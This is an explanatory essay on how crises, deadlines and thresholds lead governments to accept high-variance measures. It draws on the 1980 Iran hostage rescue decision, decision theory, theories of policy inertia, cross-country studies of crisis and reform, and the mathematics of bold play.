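# How crises and repeated warnings change the risks that governments accept

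## What it means to accept a high-variance measure

Governments often leave a problem alone for years and then, under pressure, adopt a measure they had earlier thought too uncertain to try, such as a military raid, a sudden ban or the takeover of a failing bank. These are high-variance measures, meaning that their possible outcomes range widely, from very good to very bad. Research on why governments come to accept such measures is spread across decision theory, psychology, political science and law, and a historian could usually describe the same episode in the terms of any of these fields.

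The hostage crisis in Iran is a well-documented case. On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took 66 Americans hostage. President Jimmy Carter's staff began to plan a military rescue within days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, did not think a rescue viable, according to a memorandum at the National Security Archive written while Carter's advisers were still arguing over whether to send the exiled Shah of Iran out of the United States. In a memorandum of 15 November, the CIA (1979) put the chance of success within the next two weeks at "very low". In December Carter told members of Congress that if a pre-emptive action caused bloodshed, the hostages would die and the United States would lose the world's support. He approved a rescue on 11 April 1980. The mission failed in the Iranian desert thirteen days later, with eight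 American soldiers dead and no hostages freed.

The same president was in office in April as in November, with largely the same advisers. Explaining what had changed requires a few definitions.

### Mean, variance and baseline

Each possible outcome of a policy gets a score for how good it is. The policy's mean, or expected value, is the sum of these scores after each is multiplied by the probability of its outcome. The variance is the probability-weighted average of the squared distances between the scores and the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, expresses the spread in the same units as the scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the use of these quantities to measure risk goes back to the portfolio analysis of the 1950s, in which the economists Harry Markowitz and James Tobin described each investment by its expected return and standard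 deviation.

The baseline is what one expects to happen if the current policy continues. It is a forecast, so a country can be comfortable today and still have a terrible baseline.

An invented example makes the quantities concrete. Suppose that a government can choose a steady measure, which yields 60 points out of 100 for certain, or a gamble, which yields 80 points with probability 0.4 and 0 points with probability 0.6. For the gamble,

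mean = 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 0 = 32

variance = 0.4 × (80 − 32)² + 0.6 × (0 − 32)² = 1,536

standard deviation = √1,536 ≈ 39

The steady measure has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of zero. A government that compares means will choose it over the gamble, whose mean is 28 points lower. If a crisis lowers the steady measure's yield to 40 and leaves the gamble unchanged, the steady measure is still ahead by 8 points on average. A government that then takes the gamble must have a reason other than its average yield.

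People easily confuse variance with danger, because in ordinary speech a risk is a chance of something bad. In *The Psychology of Risk*, Andreassen (1993) gives the example of an investment that is certain to lose $5. In the social scientist's sense, it is less risky than one with equal chances of gaining $10 or $15. The same can be true of policies. A measure that yields 10 points for certain has no variance, but its average is far below the gamble's mean of 32. Officials who stick to it may look cautious while getting consistently poor results.

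Variance can also rise without any loss on average. The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz proposed in 1970 to define an increase in risk as a mean-preserving spread, in which probability moves from the centre of a distribution to its tails while the mean stays the same. If the steady 60 points became an even chance of 40 or 80, the mean would still be 60 and the standard deviation would be 20. In the running example, the gamble has both a wider spread and a lower mean than the steady measure. Real proposals often combine the two as well, so a critic who calls a plan "too risky" may be objecting to the wider spread or to the lower mean.

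*Risk-Taking in International Politics* (McDermott, 1998) defines risk as variance in outcome and applies that definition to Carter's decision in the Iran hostage crisis. The White House considered five options, which it ranked from least to most risky: doing nothing, imposing sanctions, attempting a rescue, mining Iran's harbours and launching an all-out attack. McDermott's own analysis of the possible results puts the rescue as the riskiest. War could go as badly as a rescue or worse, but it offered almost no prospect of getting the hostages back, so its outcomes were mostly bad. The rescue could end very well or very badly. The administration seems to have ranked the options by danger, whereas McDermott ranked them by the spread of their outcomes. Neither ranking was calculated, and McDermott inferred the spreads from memoirs and official papers.

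### Four things that can change

A gamble that a government once refused can become acceptable in at least four ways.

The baseline can fall. In the running example, a government that compares means will switch once the steady measure yields less than 32 points, though nothing about the gamble has improved. (It will switch sooner if it needs at least 50 points to meet its essential goal, because a steady 40 then fails for certain and the gamble succeeds four times in ten.)

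A government's estimate of the probabilities can change. If the steady measure has a value of 60, the gamble has the higher mean only when the probability of the good outcome is above 0.75. If the steady measure has a value of 40, the probability only has to be above 0.5. A crisis that reduces the value from 60 to 40 therefore means that a less optimistic estimate is enough to favour the gamble. This is true whether the new estimate comes from better evidence, a better plan or wishful thinking.

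The attitude to risk can change. Decision theorists describe this attitude with a certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that a person considers exactly as good as a given gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of yielding 10 units of value or nothing, which has an expected value of 5. Someone who would be equally content with a sure 3 units is risk-averse, and someone who would give up the ticket only for more than 5 is risk-seeking. By this test, a government that prefers the gamble in our running example to a certain 40 points is risk-seeking, because it values a gamble with a mean of 32 at more than 40. This conclusion holds only if the points measure everything the government cares about. The test would wrongly classify the government that needs 50 points as risk-seeking, even though it has no taste for risk.

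Finally, a government's choice can change because different people make it or because the decision rule changes. Suppose three ministers each prefer the measure with the higher mean, and the steady measure has a mean of 40. They put the probability of the gamble's good outcome at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives the gamble means of 24, 32 and 48. Under majority rule, the steady measure wins by two votes to one. If the third minister gains the power to decide alone, as emergency law sometimes allows, the government takes the gamble even though no minister has changed their mind.

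Of these four, only the change in attitude is a change of preference. A preference here is a ranking of options whose outcomes and probabilities stay fixed. When the baseline falls, one option becomes worse, so the same ranking principle leads to a different choice. Similarly, a person who walks to work in dry weather and takes the bus in the rain has the same preferences on both days. New beliefs also change the choice without changing the principle, while a transfer of authority replaces one person's ranking with another's. The encyclopedia's entry similarly distinguishes pessimism, which concerns what a person expects, from cautiousness, which concerns how a person chooses. Someone pessimistic about the current policy may well choose a gamble, and a cautious person may do so too if the forecast is bad enough.

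The distinction matters because an observer sees only that a government refused before and accepts now, while what an opponent of the gamble can usefully contest depends on the reason for the change. If the baseline moved, the opponent can challenge the forecast of decline, and if beliefs moved, they can also challenge the odds. If authority moved, they can dispute the procedure. If the government's attitude to risk changed, there may be no factual error to point out.

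Most explanations of risk-taking under pressure emphasize one of four factors. Thresholds and deadlines matter because a falling baseline affects the remaining choices. Repeated warnings, and the habit of living with them, mainly change beliefs. Research on loss and stress concerns the attitude to risk, and research on vetoes and emergency powers concerns who may decide. The case of a leader who gambles to keep office combines the baseline with who may decide, because one person makes the decision and compares the options with a private baseline, the likely loss of the post.

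### Which of the four moved in April 1980

There is good evidence that the baseline, the chance of a release, had fallen. When militants seized the same embassy in February 1979, the Iranian government stepped in and secured the captives' release. The students who came in November expected to stay only for days. By 1 April 1980 the one serious channel of negotiation, through President Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, had collapsed. Carter opened the meeting of 11 April by calling the likelihood of a release "remote", according to the State Department's *250. Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. In a memoir quoted in the State Department's *265. Editorial Note*, Carter describes a last intelligence briefing on 23 April that offered little prospect of a release within five or six months.

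Beliefs about the rescue had also changed. At the 11 April meeting, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that the latest plans reduced the possibility of disaster, though some deaths were unavoidable, and General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported that the force had rehearsed well. It is much less clear how far the odds had actually improved. The CIA memorandum of November had urged the decision-maker to ask for an explicit estimate, citing the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961 as the reason. Before that landing, the Joint Chiefs had judged the plan's prospects "fair", meaning something like a poor mark in college, but the White House took it to mean a fair chance of success. The memorandum included a sample chart in which the odds of several rescue plans rose from week to week, but its entries were placeholders. The later numbers conflict. McDermott reports an alleged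 CIA paper of March 1980 that expected 60 per cent of the hostages to be lost, but the agency's deputy director denied that any such estimate existed. McDermott also cites a report in *Time* that the final plan allowed for 15 to 20 hostages killed.

McDermott explains the decision mainly by Carter's attitude to risk. She argues that he saw himself as losing, at home and abroad, and that people in that position accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. Her account fits the record, but so do other explanations. She finds Carter surprisingly confident that the mission would work, and even after it failed he wrote in his diary that it had had "every possibility of success". A president who believes that can order a rescue without any appetite for risk. To show that Carter's attitude had changed, we would need evidence that he would have refused the same odds against the same baseline in November,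 and no document settles that.

The formal power to decide remained with the president throughout, but the balance of influence among his advisers shifted. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who favoured patience, had lost influence to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in late 1979, and he was on holiday in Florida when Carter approved the rescue. His absence probably made little difference, because Carter heard his objections four days later and kept to the decision. Vance resigned.

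### Warnings, crises, deadlines and declarations

Accounts of government under pressure tend to confuse four kinds of event. A warning is a statement or incident that gives reason to expect a harmful event. A crisis is an event that abruptly worsens the baseline and demands a response. A deadline is a date after which an option disappears or loses much of its value. An emergency declaration is a formal act that gives officials powers they ordinarily lack.

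All four occurred in the Iranian case, at different times. American officials took the February seizure as a warning and reinforced the embassy until a memorandum to the president could describe it as "nearly impregnable short of a heavy weapons attack". That warning carried no deadline and led to no declaration. The crisis began on 4 November and had no fixed end. Ten days later, Carter declared a national emergency so that he could freeze Iranian assets under a statute on economic powers. The declaration had its own deadline. It would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it, whatever had happened to the hostages.

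The rescue had a seasonal deadline. The plan needed two nights and the day between them, and Jones told the meeting of 11 April that it might be too late by May or June because the nights were getting shorter. Politicians can also create a deadline. In November 1979 Representative Samuel Stratton introduced a resolution that called on Carter to set a date for the hostages' release and recommended "selective military action" if they were not released by then. The resolution soon had more than sixty co-sponsors.

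Warnings, crises, deadlines and emergency declarations can each occur without the others. A volcanologist may warn of an eruption that never happens, an earthquake may strike a city that had no warning, and a treaty may expire on a date that everyone has known for ten years. A government can declare an emergency over a slow-moving problem because it wants emergency powers. The four also have different effects. A warning gives people a reason to revise their beliefs but doesn't change their options, while a deadline removes the option of waiting for better information, even if nobody has learned anything new.

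### When waiting is the gamble

McDermott treats doing nothing as the option with the least variance, because it was unlikely either to free the hostages or to provoke their captors. Vance reasoned similarly at the meeting of 15 April, recorded in the State Department's *254. Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. He pointed out that the Red Cross had just accounted for all the hostages and found them well, that the European allies were about to adopt sanctions, and that a rescue might kill a third of the hostages. When Brown asked when he expected a release, Vance said he did not know, but that it might come after the Iranian parliamentary elections. Carter answered that he was also concerned about a failure to act, because the Iranian government had lately stopped disavowing threats to the hostages' lives and he did not think the rescue option would improve with time.

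Part of this disagreement comes from measuring the spread of outcomes over different periods. Over two weeks, waiting was probably safe. Over six months, it could have ended in a quiet release, in trials or in executions. The same choice can therefore have low variance in the short run and high variance later. Its variance can also depend on the kind of risk being measured. McDermott grants that doing nothing carried little military risk but a good deal of political risk.

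In the running example, the steady measure yields a certain 40 points after the crisis. Suppose instead that continuing as before yields 100 points with probability 0.4 and 0 points with probability 0.6. The mean is still 40, but the standard deviation is about 49, compared with 39 for the drastic measure. Inaction is now the high-variance choice, and an official who wants above all to narrow the range of outcomes has a reason to prefer the drastic measure, even though its mean is lower.

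The hostages came home alive through negotiation on 20 January 1981, after 444 days. Their release is some evidence about how dangerous it was to wait in April 1980, but it is only one outcome and doesn't settle whether Vance was right about the risk. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers leave a bridge unreinforced before a heavy transport, with an even chance that it will fall, and it holds. Few people would call their decision sound, even though the bridge held. The helicopter breakdowns in the desert are also a single outcome, and so are limited evidence about how risky the rescue was.

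## Why policy stays put until a crisis

Governments often wait, even though waiting can be riskier than acting. Policy inertia is the tendency of a policy to persist after the conditions that justified it have changed. A country may run a large deficit for years after every party has agreed that it must end, or keep a tariff that costs most of its citizens money.

German politicians rate themselves as more willing to take risks than voters do, which is some evidence against timidity as the reason policy stays put. *Reluctant to Reform?* (Thomas, Heß and Wagner, 2017) compared surveys that asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The 175 members of the federal parliament who replied averaged 6.4, while 106 ministry officials averaged 5.7 and voters about 4.5. However, general willingness to take risks is a weak guide to how someone votes on pensions, and politicians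 may favour an existing policy simply because it exists. Still, the main theories of inertia don't depend on anyone being timid.

### Not knowing who will gain

Voters sometimes reject reforms that would leave most of them better off. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, attribute this to uncertainty about who will gain. Everyone may know how a reform will affect the country as a whole without knowing how it will affect them. For instance, a tariff cut raises pay in exporting industries. Some workers in protected industries will gain by moving there, but they cannot tell in advance how good they will be at the new work.

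The following illustration uses the proportions of their own example. Suppose that 100 people vote on a reform. Forty of them know that they will gain 1 point each. Of the other sixty, 20 will gain 1 point and 40 will lose 1 point, and none of them knows which. For each of these sixty,

expected gain = (20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −1/3

They all vote no, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have gained from it. None of the voters miscalculated or was averse to risk.

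Now suppose that a crisis means everyone will lose half a point unless the reform passes. The sixty still expect to lose a third of a point under the reform, but they would now certainly lose half a point without it, so the reform passes unanimously. Any loss from the crisis above a third of a point would have had the same effect, while a loss just below a third would have changed no votes. Conditions can therefore get worse for years with no visible effect on support for a reform, until a small further decline produces a majority for it.

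Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that leaves most of them worse off. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, a reform gives 30 per cent of the population 0.3 points each and takes 0.067 points from everyone else. If 90 per cent are unsure where they will end up, each of them expects to gain 0.015, so everybody votes for a reform that most will regret. But these voters will discover their mistake and can repeal the reform. If they reject a reform that would have helped most of them, they never find out, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. Over repeated votes, this favours the status quo. Fernandez and Rodrik think this bias explains why business groups in South Korea, Chile and Turkey were unenthusiastic about opening their countries to trade, then defended the policy once authoritarian governments had imposed it.

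In a comment on their article, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), Ciccone argues that once a reform is in place, people move into the activities it favours and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full knowledge beforehand. If that is right, inertia protects whatever policy is in force, including one that a government adopted in a panic.

The theory also implies that a reform may have to be large to work at all, because workers will bear the cost of changing industries only if the reward is big enough. But Fernandez and Rodrik note that this reasoning fails when people are averse to risk, because a larger reform increases each person's uncertainty and can strengthen opposition. Risk-averse voters would accept a drastic reform only in a worse crisis than the one in the illustration.

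### Waiting for the other side to pay

In other cases everyone agrees that the policy must change, but not on who will bear the cost. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) describes this as a war of attrition, a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up.

In their version, a government loses part of its revenue and covers the gap partly by borrowing and partly by printing money, which causes inflation. A tax rise would close the gap and end the inflation, but either of two groups can block it, and the one that concedes first pays more than half of the new taxes. Each group knows how much inflation hurts itself but not how much it hurts the other.

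Suppose two groups must split a tax bill of 100 points, and the one that concedes pays 70 while the other pays 30. Holding out successfully saves a group 40 points. If another month of inflation costs it 2 points, waiting is worthwhile as long as the other group's chance of conceding that month is above 2/40, or 5 per cent. The groups that inflation hurts most give in first, so each month without a concession is evidence that the opponent can withstand inflation. The waiting group therefore lowers its estimate of the chance of a concession, and gives up when the estimate reaches 5 per cent.

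Alesina and Drazen write the condition for conceding as

h × (2α − 1) / r = γ × (θ + ½ − α)

Here h is the chance per unit of time that the opponent concedes, α is the share of the taxes that the conceding group pays, r is the interest rate, γ is the fraction of the deficit that the government covers through inflation and similar distorting taxes, and θ measures how much these taxes harm the group. The size of the debt does not appear because a larger debt raises both the cost of waiting and the amount that a group saves by holding out, and in this version of the model the two effects cancel.

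Delay depends on both the uneven split of taxes and the uncertainty. If the groups shared the taxes equally, neither would gain by waiting, and if each knew how much inflation hurt the other, the weaker group would see that it was going to lose and concede at once. Indexation, which ties wages and other payments to prices, makes inflation easier to live with and so prolongs the contest. The group that suffers most from inflation is often the poor, who have fewer ways to protect their savings, and it tends to end up with the larger tax bill.

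A settlement can therefore arrive without any outside event to explain it. Alesina and Drazen point out that Raymond Poincaré's 1926 programme, which stabilised French finances, was much like his 1924 programme. Similarly, the Israeli government had rejected many parts of its successful July 1985 plan before it adopted them. The evidence that the passage of time alone makes stabilisation more likely is mixed, though. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) reviews a study by Hamann and Prati, which found that stabilisation did not become more likely over time in countries with inflation above 40 per cent a year. Hamann and Prati suspect that indexation had made the inflation easier to bear.

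### Crowded agendas and many vetoes

In both of these theories, the public or the government is already paying attention to the problem. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that most problems usually don't get this attention, because a president or a legislature can deal with only a few subjects at a time. Small communities of officials, committee members and interest groups handle the rest, and they tend to share a view of their subject and make only small adjustments. One such community oversaw American nuclear power in the 1950s and much of the 1960s, and presented it as cheap, modern energy. Critics later persuaded many people that it was dangerous, and hostile committees, courts and state regulators took up the matter. Within a few years the industry lost its privileged position. Baumgartner and Jones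 call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from palaeontology for species that hardly change for long periods and then change fast.

Attention may not be enough to change policy where there are many veto points, meaning stages at which somebody can block a proposal. Suppose that a bill must get through five bodies and that each, independently, has an 80 per cent chance of passing it. The bill's chance of getting through all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If public alarm raises each body's chance moderately, to 95 per cent, the bill's chance more than doubles, to 77 per cent. By then, several years of unmet demands may have built up.

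Public budgets offer a way to check this account. If governments adjusted spending smoothly in response to many small pieces of news, the yearly changes should roughly follow a bell curve. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found that they did not in many Western democracies, both with and without presidents. Most changes were tiny, few were moderate, and far more were very large than in a bell curve.

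Statisticians measure this shape with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives extreme values great weight. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. For example, over a century, one programme's budget might alternately rise and fall by about 1.4 per cent each year, while another's stays the same for 98 years, rises by 10 per cent once and falls by 10 per cent once. The yearly changes have a variance of 2 in both cases, but the kurtosis is 1 for the first budget and 50 for the second. High kurtosis in budget data therefore means long periods of little change with rare large jumps. It describes how spending moved over time and does not directly show how uncertain the results of any one policy were. For instance, a government that suddenly buys ten times as much vaccine may know quite well what results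 to expect.

A 2003 study by Jones, Sulkin and Larsen supports the argument about vetoes. It found that kurtosis in American politics was higher for budgets and other late, more difficult stages of decision-making than for elections or news coverage. But high kurtosis can also arise when researchers pool steady programmes with volatile ones, even if each programme follows a bell curve. The shape of the distribution also doesn't show what triggered the jumps.

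### Do crises bring reform?

A crisis can break a war of attrition by making it more expensive to wait. In the illustration with the 100-point tax bill, if a month of inflation costs a group 6 points rather than 2, it will hold out only while the chance that the other side will concede is above 15 per cent. In *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms*, Drazen and Grilli (1990) concluded from this mechanism that a crisis can leave a country better off. The crisis does direct harm but also ends the stalemate sooner. Forty months of a stalemate that costs 2 points a month add up to 80 points, whereas ten months at 6 points add up to 60. If the crisis only shortened the stalemate to twenty months, the total would be 120 points and the country would be worse off.

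Economists have often taken for granted that crises bring reform. The idea is hard to test, because a country without a crisis has less to reform, and because extreme deficits and inflation rates tend to drift back towards normal anyway. Easterly and Drazen (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing extreme cases with moderately bad ones. Countries with extremely high inflation later did better than countries with moderately high inflation. The same was true of the black market premium, the gap between the street and official prices of foreign currency. They found no such pattern for budget deficits, current account deficits or shrinking economies.

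Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi did find an effect for deficits, in a large sample of rich and developing countries between 1960 and 2003. They counted a country as being in a fiscal crisis when its deficit was in the top quarter of the sample, above 4.75 per cent of GDP. In the year after such a crisis, deficits fell by an extra 1.5 percentage points of GDP in parliamentary systems and by an extra 3.4 points in presidential ones. On a 1 to 7 scale of constraints on the executive, their coefficients imply an extra cut of about 3.6 points under the least constrained executives and about 1.2 points under the most constrained. Some of the average fall is probably due to the tendency of unusually high deficits to return to more normal levels. That tendency is a weaker explanation for the differences between political systems, which fit the theory because an opponent without a veto has little reason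 to hold out.

Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021), in *Policies in Hard Times*, reached the opposite conclusion about a different kind of reform. They followed 70 countries through banking, inflation and debt crises from 1973 to 2006, and scored each country from 0 to 1 on how far it had liberalised seven areas, such as trade, banking and capital flows. In the five years beginning with a crisis, no score rose significantly and three fell by 6 to 9 per cent of their average level. No score changed significantly in democracies, while four fell in autocracies. Gokmen and colleagues suggest that autocrats who feared being overthrown closed markets to please powerful business interests. They also cite work by Mian and colleagues that found no effect of crises on financial reform, although most of those estimates were imprecise.

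Studies of other samples also disagree. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Crisis* (2012) finds that more severe crises led to faster reform in post-communist countries, most of which went through deep crises in the 1990s. In *Crises, What Crises?*, Campos, Hsiao and Nugent separated economic from political crises in more than 100 countries between 1950 and 2000. Their results for trade and labour reform varied by region and by the measure of crisis. Mahmalat and Curran's survey of this literature, also titled *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2017), concludes that the mechanism linking crises to reform is still not fully understood.

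Much of the conflict between studies comes from different definitions of reform. Halving a deficit and imposing capital controls overnight both abandon the old policy, but capital controls lower a liberalisation score. Gokmen and colleagues found that large moves away from liberal policy in banking and capital flows became more likely after crises. Their study is good evidence against the idea that crises push governments towards freer markets, but much weaker evidence that crises leave policy unchanged.

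### Plans that wait for a window

The theories so far do little to explain which measure a government will pick once it is ready to act. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) addresses this, drawing on interviews with American officials, lobbyists and researchers in health and transport policy. Kingdon describes three largely separate processes: problems come and go, specialists work on proposals, and elections and public moods shift the balance of power. A policy window is a short period in which an urgent problem or a political change allows a previously blocked proposal to pass. Some windows open on schedule, for example when a law comes up for renewal, while others follow a disaster. Windows close when attention moves on or when officials feel they have done something about the problem.

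The measure that passes is often an old one, mainly because drafting is slow. Working out the details of a law, estimating its cost and finding allies can take years, and the chance to pass it may last a few months. Ministers who want to act now have to choose from existing proposals. The supporters of those proposals are also looking for a chance to get them passed. Kingdon's example is urban mass transit, which its supporters promoted as an answer to traffic congestion, then to pollution, and then to the energy shortage.

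The other theories lead to the same conclusion. In a war of attrition, the losing group becomes more willing to pay, so the plan can stay almost the same, as Poincaré's did. In the example with 100 voters, the crisis reverses the vote on an identical reform.

An old draft has usually had years of criticism, which may have exposed its worst faults, but it may fit the new problem badly because it was meant for a different one. The whole pattern may also be weaker than it looks. Any busy field has dozens of drafts on file, so a historian can nearly always find a forerunner of whatever passed, and policy windows are easiest to recognise after a policy has passed. A fair test would have to count the crises after which ready proposals still failed.

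### Does delay make the measure larger and riskier?

People who warn against delay often say that a government that puts off a small correction will have to make a drastic one later. The necessary correction does grow when the problem accumulates. In Alesina and Drazen's model, the tax rise needed to stop the debt from growing increases every year at the interest rate multiplied by the share of the deficit that the government borrows. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and a borrowed share of 80 per cent, it grows by 4 per cent a year, so ten years of delay make it about 49 per cent larger. The same reasoning applies to an epidemic or a crack in a dam, but not to an inefficient tariff, which may do the same damage every year and take the same vote to abolish in 2030 as in 2020.

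A government's response may not grow with the problem. Poincaré's two programmes were similar, although two years of financial trouble separated them. A coalition may also agree on only half of what is needed, particularly if several of its members can block the rest.

A growing problem is not enough to support the claim about risk, because a tax rise of 49 points may be more painful than one of 33 but just as predictable in its effects. None of the cross-country studies above measured the spread of outcomes, and the nearest evidence they cite goes against the claim. Alesina and colleagues report Hamann and Prati's finding that attempts to stop inflation were more likely to succeed when inflation had been higher beforehand. They also cite Perotti's study of rich countries, where efforts to cut deficits succeeded more often when public debt was high and rising fast. Both findings cover only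 countries that eventually acted, so they leave out any that waited until no programme could be agreed.

Delay increases risk when it removes milder options or leaves too little time to test a plan. A bank regulator who acts early can require a weak bank to raise capital, but once depositors are queuing outside, the regulator may have to choose between a state takeover and a collapse. Delay can lower risk when officials use the time to learn or prepare. Delay had some of both effects in the Iranian hostage crisis, since the rescue force had time to rehearse while the negotiations fell apart.

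## How thresholds and deadlines favour gambles

A government that has delayed until only drastic options remain must still decide whether to use one. Its decision can depend on how much worse it considers a large failure than a small one. If a river is about to rise by 5 metres, a 3-metre flood wall and a 4.5-metre wall will both leave the town under water, so the extra metre and a half is worth little. Five metres is then a threshold, an outcome above which the government meets its essential goal and below which further loss matters little.

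### Passing and failing

In the running example, the steady measure yields 60 points before the crisis and 40 after it. The gamble yields 80 points with probability 0.4 and 0 points otherwise. Suppose the government needs at least 50 points. Before the crisis, the steady measure is certain to reach this threshold and the gamble has a 40 per cent chance, so the government has no reason to gamble. After the crisis, the steady measure always falls short, while the gamble has the same chance as before. A government that cares only about reaching the threshold will therefore switch to the gamble.

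Now suppose harm is graded, so that every point counts equally. After the crisis the steady measure yields 40 points and the gamble averages 32, so switching to the gamble loses 8 points on average. Two ministers could agree on every score and probability and still disagree about the gamble if one of them thinks 40 points would be about as bad as none.

Many goals are a mixture. Suppose that every point counts and that passing the threshold is worth a bonus of B points as well. After the crisis,

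steady measure = 40

gamble = 32 + 0.4 × B

The gamble is better if B is above 20, so anyone defending it has to argue that crossing the threshold matters more than 20 points of ordinary improvement. Before the crisis, the steady measure earned the whole bonus, so no value of B would have favoured the gamble.

Officials may also be unsure where the threshold lies. If it could be at 30 points rather than 50, the steady measure might still pass after the crisis. The gamble has a 40 per cent chance of passing in either case, so it is more likely to pass than the steady measure only if the government is more than 60 per cent confident that the threshold is at 50.

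A threshold can favour a gamble without being sharp. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* quotes the political scientist James Scott, who studied poor farmers in Southeast Asia and thought "danger zone" described their subsistence limit better than "level" did. Suppose the chance of meeting the goal rises evenly from zero at 20 points to certainty at 80. The steady measure's 40 points then give a 33 per cent chance, which is still lower than the gamble's 40 per cent. If the zone runs from 0 to 100 points, the harm is in effect graded, and the steady measure has a 40 per cent chance while the gamble has only 32 per cent.

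Some thresholds have a physical or legal basis. An epidemic grows while each case infects more than one other person on average, and shrinks when that average is below one. A bank that cannot pay its depositors closes. Other thresholds exist only because a politician announced a target. Missing a deficit target by a tenth of a percentage point may embarrass a minister but do the country little harm. An opponent of the gamble can ask what would go wrong at 49 points that would not go wrong at 51, and whether 40 points would really be no better than zero.

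### Bold play

Governments can sometimes choose between one large attempt and a series of small ones. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out which gives a gambler the better chance of reaching a fixed target. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains their result with the game of red and black, in which a player bets repeatedly at even money until she reaches the target or goes broke. In bold play, she stakes everything she has or the amount she still needs, whichever is smaller. In timid play, she makes the same small bet every time.

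Take a player who has 5 units, needs 10, and has a 45 per cent chance of winning each bet. Under bold play she stakes all 5 units at once and succeeds 45 per cent of the time. Under timid play with stakes of one unit, let f(x) be her chance of success when she has x units, p her chance of winning a bet, and q = 1 − p. Each bet takes her one unit up or down, so

f(x) = p × f(x + 1) + q × f(x − 1)

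with f equal to 0 when she is broke and 1 when she reaches her target of a units. If p is not exactly one half, the solution is

f(x) = ((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1)

For 5 units and a target of 10, this gives about 27 per cent.

Timid play does worse because the player stakes more money in total, and she loses on average a tenth of whatever she stakes. The bold player stakes 5 units once, so she loses half a unit on average and finishes with an average of 4.5. The timid player makes about 23 one-unit bets before the game ends, so she loses about 2.3 units on average and finishes with an average of 2.7. Both players finish with either 10 units or nothing, so dividing these averages by 10 gives their chances of success, which are 45% for the bold player and about 27% for the timid one.

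If the chance of winning each bet is 55 per cent, unit stakes become the better strategy. Every bet gains a tenth of the stake on average, so the player wants to make as many as she can. The single stake succeeds 55 per cent of the time and unit stakes about 73 per cent. At even odds, both succeed half the time.

Under bold play, a player who has 7.5 units and needs 10 stakes only 2.5, so if she loses she still has 5 units for another attempt. At 45 per cent odds, her total chance of reaching 10 is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45, or about 70 per cent. Siegrist also shows that infinitely many other strategies do just as well as bold play in an unfavourable game. For example, a player with 3.75 units can stake everything, or she can stake 1.25 and try to reach 5 first. Her chance of reaching 10 is about 31 per cent either way.

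The result holds in several variations of the game. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* extends it to a continuous version of red and black with a limit on playing time. In *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, Chen et al. describe a proof that it also holds at even money when inflation keeps moving the target further away, much as a worsening crisis might. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* adds an opponent trying to win the same money, and finds an equilibrium in which the disadvantaged player is bold and the favoured player is timid. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

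In policy, a series of small steps can therefore be the worse way to reach a fixed goal if each step loses ground on average. This doesn't mean that a government in trouble should gamble, because the bold player in the example still fails 55 per cent of the time and plays only because money short of the target is worthless to her. She also knows the odds exactly, so she learns nothing from a small bet. A government that tries a plan in one city may find out that it doesn't work, and that knowledge can be worth far more than the cost of the trial.

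The advice is also very sensitive to the odds. A minister who puts the chance of success at each step at 45 per cent would recommend the opposite strategy to one who puts it at 55 per cent, and governments rarely know such chances to within ten percentage points. In the Iranian hostage crisis, the surviving estimates of the share of hostages who would die in a rescue ranged from a minority to more than half.

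### The value of waiting

A deadline can make a large stake the better choice even in a favourable game. Suppose a player has 5 units, needs 10, and wins each bet 55 per cent of the time, but has only five bets left. If she stakes one unit at a time, she must win all five bets, which happens about 5 per cent of the time, whereas a single stake of 5 units succeeds 55 per cent of the time. If she can vary her stakes, her best chance with one or two bets left is 55 per cent. With three left, she can raise it to 57 per cent by staking 2.5 units first.

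Browne (1997), in *Reaching Goals by a Deadline*, found a similar effect in financial markets. For an investor who wants the best chance of reaching a given level of wealth by a fixed date, the best policy is an all-or-nothing bet, even though the market also offers every result in between. The policy is equivalent to buying a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if a price ends above a set level and nothing if it doesn't.

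Jarecki and Rieskamp point out in *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals* that a goal such as earning at least $100 in five choices creates a planning problem. Taking the option with the highest average payoff each time may not be the best plan. The usual way to solve such problems is dynamic programming, which starts with the last decision and works backwards.

For the running example, let V(n, s) be the government's best chance of reaching 50 points when n periods remain before the deadline and the steady measure yields s points. When no time remains,

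V(0, 60) = 1

V(0, 40) = 0.4

because a government whose steady measure yields 40 can pass only by gambling. Now suppose that one period remains, that waiting has a 50 per cent chance of restoring the steady measure to 60, and that the gamble will still be available afterwards. Then

V(1, 40) = max(0.4, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7

The government should wait. If two periods remain, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The option to wait is therefore worth nothing if the deadline is now, 30 percentage points with one period left, and 45 with two.

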